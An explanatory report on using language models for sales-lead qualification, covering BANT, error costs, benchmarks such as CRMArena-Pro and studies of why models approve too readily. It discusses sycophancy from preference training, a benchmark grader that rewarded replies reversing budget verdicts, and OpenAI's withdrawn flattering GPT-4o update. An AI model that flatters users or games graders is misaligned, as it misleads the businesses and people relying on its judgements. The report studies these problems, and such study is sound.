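# Evaluating whether AI decision support is reliable in business judgements such as prospect qualification

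## What would make a model's judgement of a prospect sound?

AI decision support is the use of artificial intelligence to advise people on a choice or to make it for them. In business, the AI is now often a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Companies give the model a description of a sales enquiry, a contract out to tender or a new venture, and it returns a recommendation with reasons, usually within seconds. A bad recommendation can read as fluently as a good one, and there is reason to suspect that models lean towards approval.

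Lead qualification is a small-scale example of the problem. A lead, or prospect, is a person or company that might buy but that the seller has not yet accepted as a sales opportunity. Qualifying a lead means deciding whether it deserves further sales effort. A large seller makes this decision thousands of times a year, often has written criteria for it, and eventually learns which of the leads it pursued became customers. Yet there is little public evidence on how well language models qualify leads, and much of it comes from firms that sell the software.

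### Qualifying a lead

Qualification comes near the start of a sale. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), a test of language models on simulated company records, divides the sales process into five stages: qualification, discovery (learning about the customer's situation in detail), quote, negotiation and closing. The work becomes expensive after qualification, when sellers research the customer's industry, arrange demonstrations, write tailored proposals and prepare contracts. Companies therefore want to drop hopeless leads before that work begins.

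The best-known checklist for qualifying prospects is BANT, short for budget, authority, need and timeline. *BANT*, Nordli's guide for the technology site Built In, traces it to a team of IBM sales leaders in the 1950s. The seller checks whether the customer has the money, whether the person on the phone can commit it, whether the product would solve a real problem, and whether the customer wants that problem solved by a date the seller can meet.

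Those questions leave a lot open. IBM's *Budget Authority Need Timeframe (BANT) Criteria Template v3.4*, a November 2008 form for outside firms that sold IBM software, shows how one company settled them. Under budget, the seller had to describe how and when the customer had approved the money or would do so, so a customer without a budget today could still pass. Authority meant at least one top executive or head of a business line; IBM did not accept purchasing staff as decision-makers. For need, the seller described the customer's business problem and the benefits of the proposed product. For timeframe, the seller gave the dates of the main decisions and the criteria behind them, and the expected closing date had to be at least 15 days away. IBM warned that it would reject any record missing any of the four descriptions. Another company could reasonably settle each of these points differently,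 so "this lead meets BANT" has no fixed meaning until somebody writes down whose version applies.

A model that qualifies leads works from some of the material a sales representative would use, such as call transcripts, email threads, price lists, written policies and CRM records (the company's database of contacts, calls, quotes and deals). Microsoft's *Use agents in Dynamics 365 Sales* describes a commercial example, the Sales Qualification Agent. An administrator gives it details of the company and its products, a profile of the company's target customers, the criteria for handing a lead to a human seller, and documents or websites to draw on. The agent then compares each lead with the customer profile (industry, size, location), looks for signs of interest in the lead's emails, applies BANT, and rates the lead as a high, moderate or low fit. In one mode it only researches the lead and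 drafts an email, while in the other it writes to leads itself and passes on those that meet the criteria.

Other systems return a number, which the company can use to rank its leads, or a list of the BANT factors that a lead fails. The form matters because a model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. If a lead lacks the budget but the model lists authority as the problem, the representative may spend a week looking for a more senior contact who has no more money to spend.

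One wrong verdict on a small lead does little harm, but the harm adds up when a company has many leads and little time to pursue them. OpenAI (2025) reported receiving thousands of sales enquiries a month, with enough staff to talk to only a small fraction. Microsoft, in promoting its agent, describes sending hundreds of emails to book two or three meetings, of which perhaps one produces a qualified opportunity. Sabnis, Chatterjee and colleagues (2013), in *The sales lead black hole*, give 70% as the share of marketing departments' leads that sales representatives never pursue, possibly because other work competes for their time. A team that pursues a poor lead therefore has less time for better ones. A wrong verdict on a large bid involves more money and is harder to undo: the company cannot recover months of proposal work, it may have to honour a promised price or delivery date, and a customer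 it turned away may already have signed with a competitor. A human representative who is too willing to pursue hopeless leads also wastes mainly his or her own time, whereas a model with the same bias applies it to every lead in the company.

### Following the rules, predicting the sale, improving the decision

A model's judgement of a prospect could be called sound because it follows the company's stated qualification rules, because it correctly predicts whether the prospect will buy, or because it leads to a better decision than the company would have made without it. People tend to confuse these standards, but a judgement can meet one and fail another.

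*Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) describes a case from simulated sales records. A customer wants nine units at $599.99 each, has about $4,000 to spend, and needs installation within a day. On the call, the sales representative assures the customer that the order fits the budget and that one day is enough. But the order comes to $5,399.91, roughly $1,400 over budget, and nine units take three days to install under the company's policy. The lead therefore fails on budget and timeline. If a model approves it, anyone with the price list and the installation policy can prove that the model made a mistake.

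Now suppose (this part is not in Balakavi's paper) that the customer hears the real price, finds another $1,400, agrees to wait, and buys. The approval broke the rules but turned out to be a correct prediction, and a model that followed policy and rejected the lead would have lost the company a customer. The opposite can also happen. If the order were for only four units, which cost $2,399.96 and take one day to install, and the contact had full authority and a genuine need, the lead would pass on every factor, but the customer might still buy from a competitor.

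Neither outcome shows whether the model helped. If the representative would have pursued the order regardless, the model's approval changed nothing, even if its prediction was correct. And if pursuing the order took up the week when a much larger customer was waiting for a reply, the company was worse off for acting on the prediction, even though it was correct.

Sales writers have complained for years that prospects who fail a checklist may still go on to buy. Mitchell (2019) objected that BANT starts with budget, when buyers are unlikely to have set money aside for a need they have not yet recognised. Capterra's *How To Update Your Team’s BANT Sales Process* reports a similar criticism from the research firm Gartner, that BANT overlooks demand that is only beginning to form. These are trade-press opinions unsupported by measurements, but a company that strictly follows any fixed checklist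 will turn away some future buyers.

It is still useful to check whether a model follows the rules, because rules have purposes besides forecasting. A limit on installation times, for example, keeps sellers from promising what the engineers cannot deliver. Rule-following is also easy to check, since the records already contain the answer. To test predictions, a company has to wait until leads have bought or gone elsewhere, which can take months. The older research on prediction is mostly about statistical scoring. *The relevance of lead prioritization*, a 2025 paper on scoring business leads, cites a method for estimating the probability of conversion at a Portuguese telecommunications company and a comparison in which data-mining tools could turn out weaker than traditional methods. To show that a model improved decisions, the company also has to compare them with what its staff would have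 done without it.

Published figures often measure none of the three. OpenAI reports that its sales assistant went from 60% accuracy to 98% on first emails. Its own sales representatives set the standard by correcting the drafts, and their corrections then became training data. So the 98% appears to measure agreement with the representatives about what to write, not how many recipients bought. OpenAI also credits the assistant with millions of dollars in yearly revenue, but doesn't estimate how many of those customers would have signed anyway.

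Microsoft published a more elaborate test of its agent, with over 300 leads and three synthetic seller companies. It reports that the agent beat ChatGPT by 6% on company research, 20% on outreach emails and 16% in qualification conversations. A language model gave the scores, from 0 to 10, and people reviewed a sample of them. The criteria include clarity, personalisation, correct handover to a human, and how well the agent's questions covered the four BANT factors. They do not include whether a lead went on to buy, which could not be measured because the customers were simulated. Both companies were describing their own technology. An agent could also do well on most of these criteria and still be a poor judge of which leads deserve a seller's time.

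The better comparison is in *Rethinking Sales Lead Scoring with LLM-Based Hierarchical Preference Ranking* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which reports a 132-day trial, across one Chinese province, of a system that ranks leads for an electric-vehicle brand. One group of sales specialists used the new ranking, and another group with similar past results used a conventional one. The first group's conversion rate was 9.5% higher in relative terms. This is evidence about decisions because it compares what people sold with and without the system. However, the researchers work for Li Auto, a carmaker with an interest in the result. The trial also compared the system only with an older ranking, so it does not show how specialists would have done by their own judgement. And the system was a small language model that the team had retrained on past leads to output scores, which is very different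 from asking a general chatbot for its opinion of a prospect.

### What the two errors cost

A false approval is a verdict to pursue a lead that the company should have turned down, and a false rejection is a verdict to drop one that it should have pursued. How many of each a company can tolerate depends on the money at stake.

Suppose a company has 1,000 leads, of which 50 would buy if it pursued them. The base rate, which is the share of all opportunities of a kind that succeed, is then 5%. This is the best estimate for a lead the company knows nothing else about. Pursuing a lead costs $1,500, and a sale earns $20,000 before that cost. If a lead has probability *p* of buying, pursuing it brings in $20,000 × *p* on average, so it is worth pursuing when *p* is above 1,500 ÷ 20,000, or 7.5%. The typical lead, at 5%, falls below that threshold, so the company gains only if a person or a model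 can pick out the leads above it.

Suppose a model approves 45 of the 50 buyers and 40% of the other 950 leads, which is 380. The company pursues 425 leads for $637,500, makes 45 sales worth $900,000, and gains $262,500. A more lenient model approves the same 45 buyers but also 70% of the rest, or 665 leads. The company then pursues 710 leads for $1,065,000 and loses $165,000.

| What the company does | Leads pursued | Buyers among them | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Gain or loss |
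|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the first model (approves 40% of non-buyers) | 425 | 45 | 10.6% | 90% | 61.5% | +$262,500 |
| Uses the lenient model (approves 70% of non-buyers) | 710 | 45 | 6.3% | 90% | 33% | −$165,000 |
| Pursues every lead | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 100% | 5% | −$500,000 |
| Rejects every lead | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 95% | $0 |

Precision is the share of approved opportunities that turn out to be good. Recall is the share of good opportunities that the model finds. The two models have identical recall, so a company that tested them only on its past customers would see no difference between a model that earns it $250,000 and one that loses money.

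Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is worse than uninformative here. Rejecting every lead is 95% accurate and sells nothing, while the profitable model manages 61.5%. The trouble is that accuracy counts both errors alike. In this example a false approval wastes $1,500, and a false rejection forgoes $18,500 (the $20,000 less the cost of pursuit), about twelve times as much. The break-even threshold follows from those two costs:

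threshold = cost of a false approval ÷ (cost of a false approval + cost of a false rejection) = 1,500 ÷ (1,500 + 18,500) = 7.5%.

If each pursuit were a formal bid that cost $8,000 to prepare, the same formula would give 40%, and the company should want a far stricter model for the same leads.

It also follows that counting a model's failures doesn't show whether it approves too many leads. The profitable model approves 380 leads that never buy, nearly nine in every ten it approves. With 45 buyers found, the company would still break even if the model approved 555 non-buyers, or 58% of all non-buyers. But that margin depends on the base rate. If only 20 of the 1,000 leads were buyers, and the same model still approved 90% of buyers and 40% of everyone else, it would approve 410 leads, 18 of whom would buy. Precision would fall to 4.4%, and the gain of $262,500 would become a loss of $255,000.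 A vendor's model that is profitable at one company can therefore lose money at another.

A model's precision can be above the threshold even when many of the leads it approved are below it, because precision is an average over all approved leads and the threshold applies to each one. If 200 of the first model's 425 approvals were doubtful cases containing only 5 buyers, each would have a 2.5% chance of buying. Dropping them would save $300,000 in pursuit costs and lose $100,000 in sales, raising the overall gain to $462,500. The company can do this only if the model gives scores as well as yes-or-no verdicts, and only if those scores are well calibrated, meaning that about one in forty leads with a stated chance of 2.5% buys.

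When there are too few staff to pursue every lead above the threshold, the ranking at the top of the list matters more than the threshold. Zhang and colleagues worked with 6.14 million leads, of which 1.33% ended in an order. In the top thousandth of their ranking, 25.76% of leads converted, compared with 14.41% for the best conventional method they tried. That is a large gain in precision, but if the leads in the test converted at the overall rate, the top thousandth held only about 2% of all the buyers, and the top twentieth held only a quarter. This may partly explain why a ranking that looked so much better on past data raised conversions by only 9.5% when salespeople used it.

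## Can models apply a company's own rules to a sales lead?

To test whether a model follows a company's qualification rules, researchers need realistic customer records. Companies rarely publish theirs, so the public tests use invented ones.

### A simulated company with known answers

Lead qualification is one of the tasks in CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark that the CRM software maker Salesforce released in May 2025. Huang and colleagues used language models to generate the records of two fictional companies, one that sells to businesses (29,101 records) and one that sells to consumers (54,569). The records include price lists, quotes, emails, call transcripts and articles that set out company policy. The benchmark has 19 tasks for each company, with 100 questions per task.

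Ten professionals per company, who all used Salesforce several times a day, spent 45 minutes on sample questions and then rated the data. Of these, 66.7% found the business-to-business data realistic or very realistic, and 62.3% said the same of the consumer data. The ratings are better evidence about the layout of the records than about how the simulated customers and salespeople behave. Huang and colleagues don't report how many questions the professionals answered correctly, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

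For each lead-qualification question, the model must decide whether a named lead qualifies and, if not, which of the four BANT factors it fails. The question includes an instruction to look for call transcripts with the lead and the relevant policy articles, which the model has to find by writing database queries. An answer counts only if it matches the key exactly, so "budget" scores zero if the lead fails on both budget and timeline.

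Huang and colleagues group lead qualification under "policy compliance" with three other tasks: checking whether a quote contains a forbidden product configuration, whether it breaks pricing policy, and whether a customer-service solution conflicts with a policy article. For the company that sells to businesses, OpenAI's o1 answered 43.3% of the policy questions correctly and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.0% when given the whole question at once. Gemini scored 83% on assigning leads and service cases to the right employee, which also requires finding records and following stated criteria. When a simulated user released the information bit by bit, o1's policy score fell to 33.8% and Gemini's to 27.0%. Lead qualification has no separate score, so these figures don't show how often either model approved a lead it should have turned down.

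Both models are now old, but the next generation did no better on the same questions. *CRMWeaver* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports policy scores of 42.5% for Kimi-K2 and 37.7% for Qwen3-235B, although both scored at least 90% on assigning leads and cases. The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, also trained a small model on synthetic business questions. It had the best score of any model on database questions, 73.0%, but one of the worst on policy, 27.3%, so training it to find and add up records evidently did not teach it to apply written rules.

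Newer models do better on newer tests, but their scores can't be compared with o1's 43.3% because the tasks are different. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, another Salesforce test, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) gave sixteen systems 555 tasks, such as processing a transaction correctly without altering other customers' records. Overall success ranged from 64% to 84%. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems avoided the forbidden actions in 91.2% of trials but completed the whole task in only 66.8%, compared with 82.1% on tasks without prohibitions. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested systems on office work in areas such as human resources and IT support, and the best score was 51%, for Claude Fable 5.

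Salesforce also has a commercial interest in low scores for other companies' models. Its *Why Generic LLM Agents Fall Short in Enterprise Environments* presents the CRMArena-Pro results as a reason to use Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. It describes the models as lacking context from company data, although in the experiment they had a description of the database and could query it. It gives no score for Agentforce on the same questions.

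### What a salesperson's assurance is worth

Balakavi provides the most detailed evidence on lead qualification itself, using the 100 qualification questions for the company that sells to businesses. In his first experiment, models read only the transcript of a sales call. A call can reveal whether the contact needs the product and has authority to buy it. But the models also needed the price list to tell whether the order fit the budget, and the company's installation policy to tell whether installation would be on time, and they had neither document.

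The models did have the salesperson's claims. In all 100 calls the salesperson said the timeline would work, and in 76 they said the order fitted the budget. According to the company's records, 12 of the timelines and 23 of the budgets failed, and in 31 of those 35 failures the salesperson had said there was no problem. Balakavi tested seven models from four companies on these 31 cases, and each model wrongly accepted between 27 and 30 of them (87% to 97%). The exact rates are uncertain with so few cases, but there was no sign that better models made fewer mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly accepted 28, while Claude Fable 5.1 and the much older GPT-4o each accepted 29.

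A salesperson usually wants the deal to go ahead, so the assurance comes from an interested source. Researchers call the skill of handling such claims vigilance. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) describes it as using what a listener knows about a speaker's trustworthiness and incentives to judge how far the listener should change their mind. People have this skill to some degree. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people found scientific work less credible after learning that it had private funding. This problem differs from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, because the salesperson in the transcript is not the user.

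Balakavi's counts show that the salesperson's assurances about timeline and budget were worthless as evidence. The salesperson gave the timeline assurance in every call, including the 12 where it was false. Salespeople gave the budget assurance in 57 of the 77 calls where the order fit the budget (74%) and in 19 of the 23 where it did not (83%). As a result, 25% of the leads with a budget assurance were over budget, compared with 23% of all leads. Real salespeople may be more informative than simulated ones, particularly if they have to answer for deals that fall through.

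Balakavi's conclusion that the models were "persuaded, not informed" doesn't follow from his evidence. He argues that a missing price list cannot explain the errors because 31 of the 35 failures came with a contradictory claim. But in those 31 cases the model was given a false claim without the document that would have exposed it, so either the claim or the missing document could explain the error. Separating the two would require comparing failures with and without a claim, and only three of the failures had none. Balakavi also did not vary the claim, for example by deleting the sentence and leaving the rest of the call unchanged. He acknowledges that the result therefore doesn't prove a causal effect, and leaves that experiment to future work. He also did not test whether it would help to tell the models that the salesperson had an incentive to be optimistic.

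There are two further reasons to doubt that persuasion was the main cause. First, most of the orders were fine, with 88 of the timelines and 77 of the budgets meeting the company's rules. A model that ignored the salesperson and assumed that budget and timeline were acceptable unless it saw a problem would also have cleared all 31 cases. Second, models changed their verdicts once they had the facts. Claude Sonnet 5 had cleared 30 of the 31 cases. In a later experiment, it received the price list, answered a narrow question about each factor, and caught 16 of 19 budget failures and 7 of 10 timeline failures, even though the same assurances were still in the transcripts.

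What a company should do about the problem depends on its cause. If the models only lacked information, giving them the price list and the installation policy solves it. But if they give too much weight to what salespeople say, the problem remains wherever there is no record to check against, such as when a salesperson says on a call that the customer's boss is already on board or that the customer is desperate for a replacement.

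### Giving the model the records

The obvious remedy is to give the model the price list and the policy and ask again. Balakavi did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on all 100 leads. He scored the answers in two ways. The strict score requires exactly the right set of failing factors. The looser score requires every failing factor but ignores any wrongly added ones. If a lead fails on budget and timeline, an answer of "budget, authority and timeline" passes only the looser score.

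With the records, the looser score rose from 58 to 67, but the strict score fell from 41 to 18. The model found more of the real failures but also reported many that did not exist. A version with what Balakavi calls a conservative prompt had a strict score of only 11. Because 20 of the 100 leads met all four factors, a program that called every lead qualified would have had a strict score of 20. The looser score is also easy to inflate, because a program that listed all four factors as failed every time would satisfy it on each of the 80 leads that failed at least one.

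GPT-4o, the larger model from the same period, showed the same pattern. Its strict score fell from 53 without the records to 20 with them, and the number of qualified leads it correctly passed fell from 15 out of 20 to 6. Its correct answers about authority also fell, from 25 out of 27 to 8, because it added budget or timeline failures to them.

The same model can approve too many leads or reject too many, depending on the information it is given. A company that noticed only the false approvals, and supplied the records to prevent them, might have turned away 14 of its 20 qualified leads. If sales are worth much more than the effort of pursuing a lead, those rejections could easily be the more expensive mistake. They are also evidence against persuasion as a full explanation, since these models stopped accepting the salesperson's claims even when the claims were correct.

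However, Balakavi reports this comparison only for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Newer models may handle the records much better, so we can't assume that a current model would lose more than half its accuracy when given a price list.

### Letting code apply the rules

Balakavi's remedy, which he calls extract-then-compute, is to have the model read the call and ordinary program code apply the rules. The model uses the transcript to fill in a short form with the products and quantities, the stated budget, the required date, and its own judgements on authority and need. The code then looks up the prices, adds up the order, and finds the installation time for that number of units. It compares the total with the budget and the installation time with the required date.

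The nine-unit order described earlier is Balakavi's illustration of the method. His full version adds another problem, because the contact also says they will run the purchase by a vice-president.

| Factor | What the model extracts from the call | What the code does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Nine units; about $4,000 to spend | Computes 9 × $599.99 = $5,399.91 and compares it with $4,000 | Fails |
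| Timeline | Installation needed within one day | Finds that an order of five or more units takes three days | Fails |
| Authority | The contact will consult a vice-president | Passes on the model's judgement | Fails |
| Need | A genuine need | Passes on the model's judgement | Passes |

The correct answer is therefore authority, budget and timeline. Balakavi contrasts this with a GPT-5 agent that searched the database itself and concluded that the lead was qualified. The agent's six steps cost about $0.08 in total, while the extraction cost about $0.0002. He describes the values in this example as illustrative, so the example explains the method but isn't evidence that it works.

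On the 100 leads, GPT-4o-mini got a strict score of 85 when code applied the rules and 41 when it worked from the transcript alone. GPT-4o reached 89. Balakavi developed the method on 80 of these leads, but GPT-4o also got 90% on the 20 he had held back. The salesperson's claim was false in 31 cases, and the method caught 25 to 28 of them, depending on the model.

However, extract-then-compute both breaks one large question into four small ones and moves the arithmetic from the model to the code. To separate these effects, Balakavi gave the model the price list and had it fill in the same form and also say whether budget and timeline failed. He scored those answers, then had code work out budget and timeline from the completed form and scored the new results.

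| Model | Strict score when the model decides budget and timeline | Strict score when code decides them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 85 |
| o3-mini | 62 | 80 |
| GPT-5 | 64 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 | 80 |

The code made a very large difference for GPT-4o-mini. It added four or five points for Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.6, which is within the margin of error for 100 leads. Those two models' remaining mistakes are not mainly arithmetic. The program could not read four of Sonnet 5's answers, and five of Kimi's requests timed out. Balakavi counted all of these as wrong in both columns. GPT-5 and o3-mini mostly did the sums correctly, but they still reported failures on leads that qualified, and the code removed those false alarms.

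Balakavi attributes the gain to the computation, not the form of the questions. That fits the jump from 43 to 85, but his other figures suggest that the questions matter too. GPT-4o-mini scored 18 when it had the records and gave one overall verdict, and 43 when it had the price list and answered factor by factor. The prompts also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the questions. There is no figure for Sonnet 5 giving a single verdict with the records in view, which is how most people would ask a chatbot. Its score of 76 may depend heavily on being asked about each factor separately.

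Writing the rules as code can also introduce errors. The installation policy sets the time by the highest volume threshold an order reaches, so four units take one day and five take three. Balakavi first programmed this the wrong way round, which made small orders fail on timeline and lowered the score on his development leads by about 50 points. An error that large is easy to notice, but a program can also contain errors and still give the correct answer. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) describes a published program for a tax case that counted a dependent father twice and left out the taxpayer herself. It arrived at the correct $4,000 of exemptions because the two mistakes cancelled out, but it would have failed on another family.

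The model can also fill in the form wrongly, since it reads the same optimistic call. If it records a budget of $6,000 where the customer said $4,000, the code will calculate correctly from the wrong figure and approve the order. When the extracted product name matches nothing in the price list, Balakavi's code passes the lead on budget. He regards this as the safe option because the code does not invent a price, but a company worried about false approvals would do better to send such leads to a person. The code never checks authority or need, and GPT-4o got need right on only 12 of the 15 leads where that was the fault, its worst result on any factor.

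Balakavi works for AmpUp, which sells sales software built on extract-then-compute, so he has an interest in showing that models do badly without it. He has published the result for each lead, so others can check his figures, and he reports that the gains on newer models are small. Nobody independent appears to have repeated the experiment, and it covers only one kind of question about one simulated company.

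### When the rules do not settle the answer

Balakavi also tried to show that the method works beyond lead qualification. Before writing any code, he recorded a prediction that it would reach at least 85% on another CRMArena-Pro task. This task involves deciding whether a quote breaks the company's rules on product configurations and identifying which policy article it violates. The facts were already in database rows and the rulebook was short, so the task looked easier than reading sales calls.

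The prediction failed. No rule that Balakavi could build from the available information matched more than about 68% of the answers. In three of the questions, the customer's quote is for 20 units of a product called CloudLink Designer, which has a stated limit of 15. In the answer key, one of these quotes is marked as breaking the quantity limit, another as missing a required bundle, and the third as compliant, yet every field that could distinguish them is identical. Balakavi suspects that whoever generated each quote had one particular rule in mind, and that this intention is what was recorded in the key. He found a similar problem in the task about customer-service solutions and gave up building a solver for it.

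Both of these tasks belong to the same group of four as lead qualification, so they make up half of the questions behind o1's policy-compliance score of 43.3%. If their answers don't follow from the records, even a flawless model could not come near 100%, and some of the low scores reflect bad questions. It is not known how many, because Balakavi did not prove that no rule exists, and he examined only the company that sells to businesses.

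Tests of rule-following seem prone to such faults. Xiao and Cai audited nine other public tests in which models apply written policies, and found wrong answer keys, faulty scoring programs and questions that lacked necessary information. One test had 279 groups of identically worded questions with conflicting answers. In another, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read a tax bill of $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. Correcting this raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models, without any change to the answers themselves.

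In their most relevant example for sales, an AI agent must tell each manager the total cost of some equipment and whether the manager's budget covers it. Xiao and Cai submitted replies that gave the correct totals but omitted or reversed the budget verdicts. The scoring program gave these replies full marks, so an agent could get a perfect score while telling every manager to buy equipment they cannot afford.

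A company that writes its own test of lead qualification can make the same mistakes. If its policy says only that a customer must have "adequate budget", two sales managers may reasonably disagree about a customer who has $4,000 now and expects more next quarter. A model's score on that lead would then depend on which manager wrote the answer key. Balakavi similarly concludes that his own method needs an exact policy and enough available facts to apply it.

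### Scoring the conversation instead of the verdict

Microsoft bases its claim that its agent beats ChatGPT on its Sales Qualification Bench. In the part on qualification conversations, three of the five criteria cover how well the agent answers the customer's questions, how well it understands what the customer wants, and how readable its replies are, although the test's name suggests that it measures qualification decisions. The other two criteria are handover to a human and coverage of the BANT factors.

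Microsoft's two accounts of the scoring differ. *Dynamics 365 sets the bar for agentic sales qualification on new benchmark* reports that human reviewers and a model, GPT-5.1, independently scored each answer from 1 to 10. According to Microsoft's technical post, the model scored every answer and people checked only a sample. If the technical post is right, the results depend heavily on a model judge, which may be lenient. But even careful human judges would have scored the quality of the conversation, because none of the five criteria covers whether the decision to pursue or drop a lead was correct.

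The handover criterion comes closest to testing this. Microsoft told both systems to hand a lead over once it met the qualification criteria, so an agent could in principle lose marks for handing over an unqualified lead. But the published definition is about recognising when a human needs to step in, for instance because the customer has a legal question or asks for a meeting. Suppose the customer who wants nine units for $4,000 asks for a meeting. An agent that asked about budget, authority, need and timeline, replied clearly and passed the lead on would do well on all five criteria, even though a seller would then spend time on an order that is $1,400 over budget.

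Microsoft nevertheless writes that the agent's questions helped it hand over "better qualified leads", and advertises that the agent automatically disqualifies poor ones. To support either claim, Microsoft would need to report how many leads the agent passed that should have failed, and how many good ones it dropped, but neither account gives those numbers.

One of the criteria for researching a company may even favour approval, because it rewards a report for tying its findings to the seller's products and explaining the customer's need for or interest in them. Microsoft's sample report, on whether Brazil's water agency might buy Microsoft Teams, cites the agency's strategy, digital plans and news as evidence that it needs Teams. It also treats the agency's total budget of 458.63 million reais as a sign of "strong purchasing capacity", although that figure doesn't show whether any money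 is set aside for communication software. A report that correctly concluded that the agency had no use for Teams would have been unlikely to score well on that criterion.

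## Why do models approve opportunities too readily?

Balakavi's models approved nearly every order that a salesperson had wrongly vouched for, but they had no price list or installation policy to check the orders against. Missing documents are only one possible reason for a lenient verdict. The developer may have trained the model to please people, the write-up of the opportunity may read like a success story, the user's question may encourage a yes, or the prompt may leave out how rarely such opportunities succeed. Several of these can be true at once, and the evidence for them is uneven. Researchers have studied training on human preferences closely, though not on sales leads, while the effect of a write-up that reads like a success story is still mostly conjecture.

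### How ratings become a reward

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Its developer then usually adds preference training, which teaches the model to give answers that people prefer. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the preference model, which gives any answer a score called the reward. The developer then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

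Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this procedure does to agreement. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, its technical name.) In the ideal case, the best balance between reward and penalty has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ penalty weight)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 100%. Suppose that before training a model approves a doubtful lead 30% of the time, the reward is 1 higher for approving than for rejecting, and the penalty weight is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of approval by exp(1 ÷ 0.5), or about 7.4, which raises them from 0.43 (30 to 70) to 3.17. The model now approves the same lead 76% of the time.

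The size of the reward advantage depends on how often raters prefer the approving answer. Under the standard method, a reward difference of *d* between two answers means that raters choose the higher-scoring one with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*d*)). An advantage of 1 therefore means that raters prefer the approving answer 73% of the time. The table shows how other preference rates would affect the same lead, with the same penalty weight.

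| How often raters prefer the approving answer | Reward advantage of approving | Odds of approval multiplied by | Approval after training (30% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 59% | 0.36 | 2.1 | 47% |
| 52.5% | 0.1 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 27% | −1.0 | 0.14 | 5% |

Even a mild preference among raters can noticeably change a model's verdicts, and raters who prefer candid rejections would make the model stricter. The effect also depends on how sure the model was before preference training, so it should be largest for borderline leads. If the model would have approved a lead 1% of the time, a reward advantage of 1 for approval raises that rate to only 7%.

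The formula assumes unlimited rating data and perfect training. The example also assumes that all approving answers receive the same reward, but these rewards vary. Shapira and colleagues show that a few approving answers with extremely high rewards can push a model towards approval even if approving answers receive lower rewards on average.

They also tested how often real preference models reward agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public preference models. For 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger samples, agreement with the user's mistake rose on those questions but fell on the rest.

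### What raters prefer

Ajeya Cotra in 2021, and Ethan Perez and colleagues in 2022, suggested that human ratings teach models to agree with users. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested this idea in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from the company's rating data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but truthful answers also had an advantage, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

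Optimizing answers with a preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's preference model to select the best of several answers, two of the forms of sycophancy they measured became less common. But some forms became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so preference training can't be the only cause.

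Agreement is not always a fault, since the user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Meta, therefore analyses three sets of human ratings and looks separately at cases where the user's claim was valid and cases where it was not. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters chose it about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers. The figure was 52.5% in Community Alignment, which collects ratings from five countries. These are the preferences in the middle rows of the table above, although the raters were comparing general conversation, not verdicts on leads.

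The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, which weakens the explanation that raters simply reward flattery. It also depended on who did the rating. When users made invalid moral claims, raters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A business plan is perhaps closest to the category of unverifiable claims about the user's own actions and work, where raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 8 or 9 points in two of the three datasets and slightly favoured the less agreeable one in the third.

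Developers increasingly use models as raters, which need written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the criteria rewarded it anyway. Those for social harmony favoured answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained a small Llama model on criteria that emphasised the value and, separately, on criteria that emphasised its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria emphasised the values and 36.9% when they emphasised the opposites. The researchers had picked these values because they expected an effect. For 20 values chosen at random, emphasising the value raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

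These studies make it plausible that preference training contributes to uncritical approval, but none of them measured how models judge business opportunities. This explanation also depends on which answer the user wants to hear. A founder presumably hopes for a yes, but a sales manager with 1,000 leads and four representatives may be just as pleased with a short list.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

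OpenAI ran into the problem when it released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the fullest account. OpenAI rolled the version out over 24 and 25 April. By Sunday, 27 April, it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

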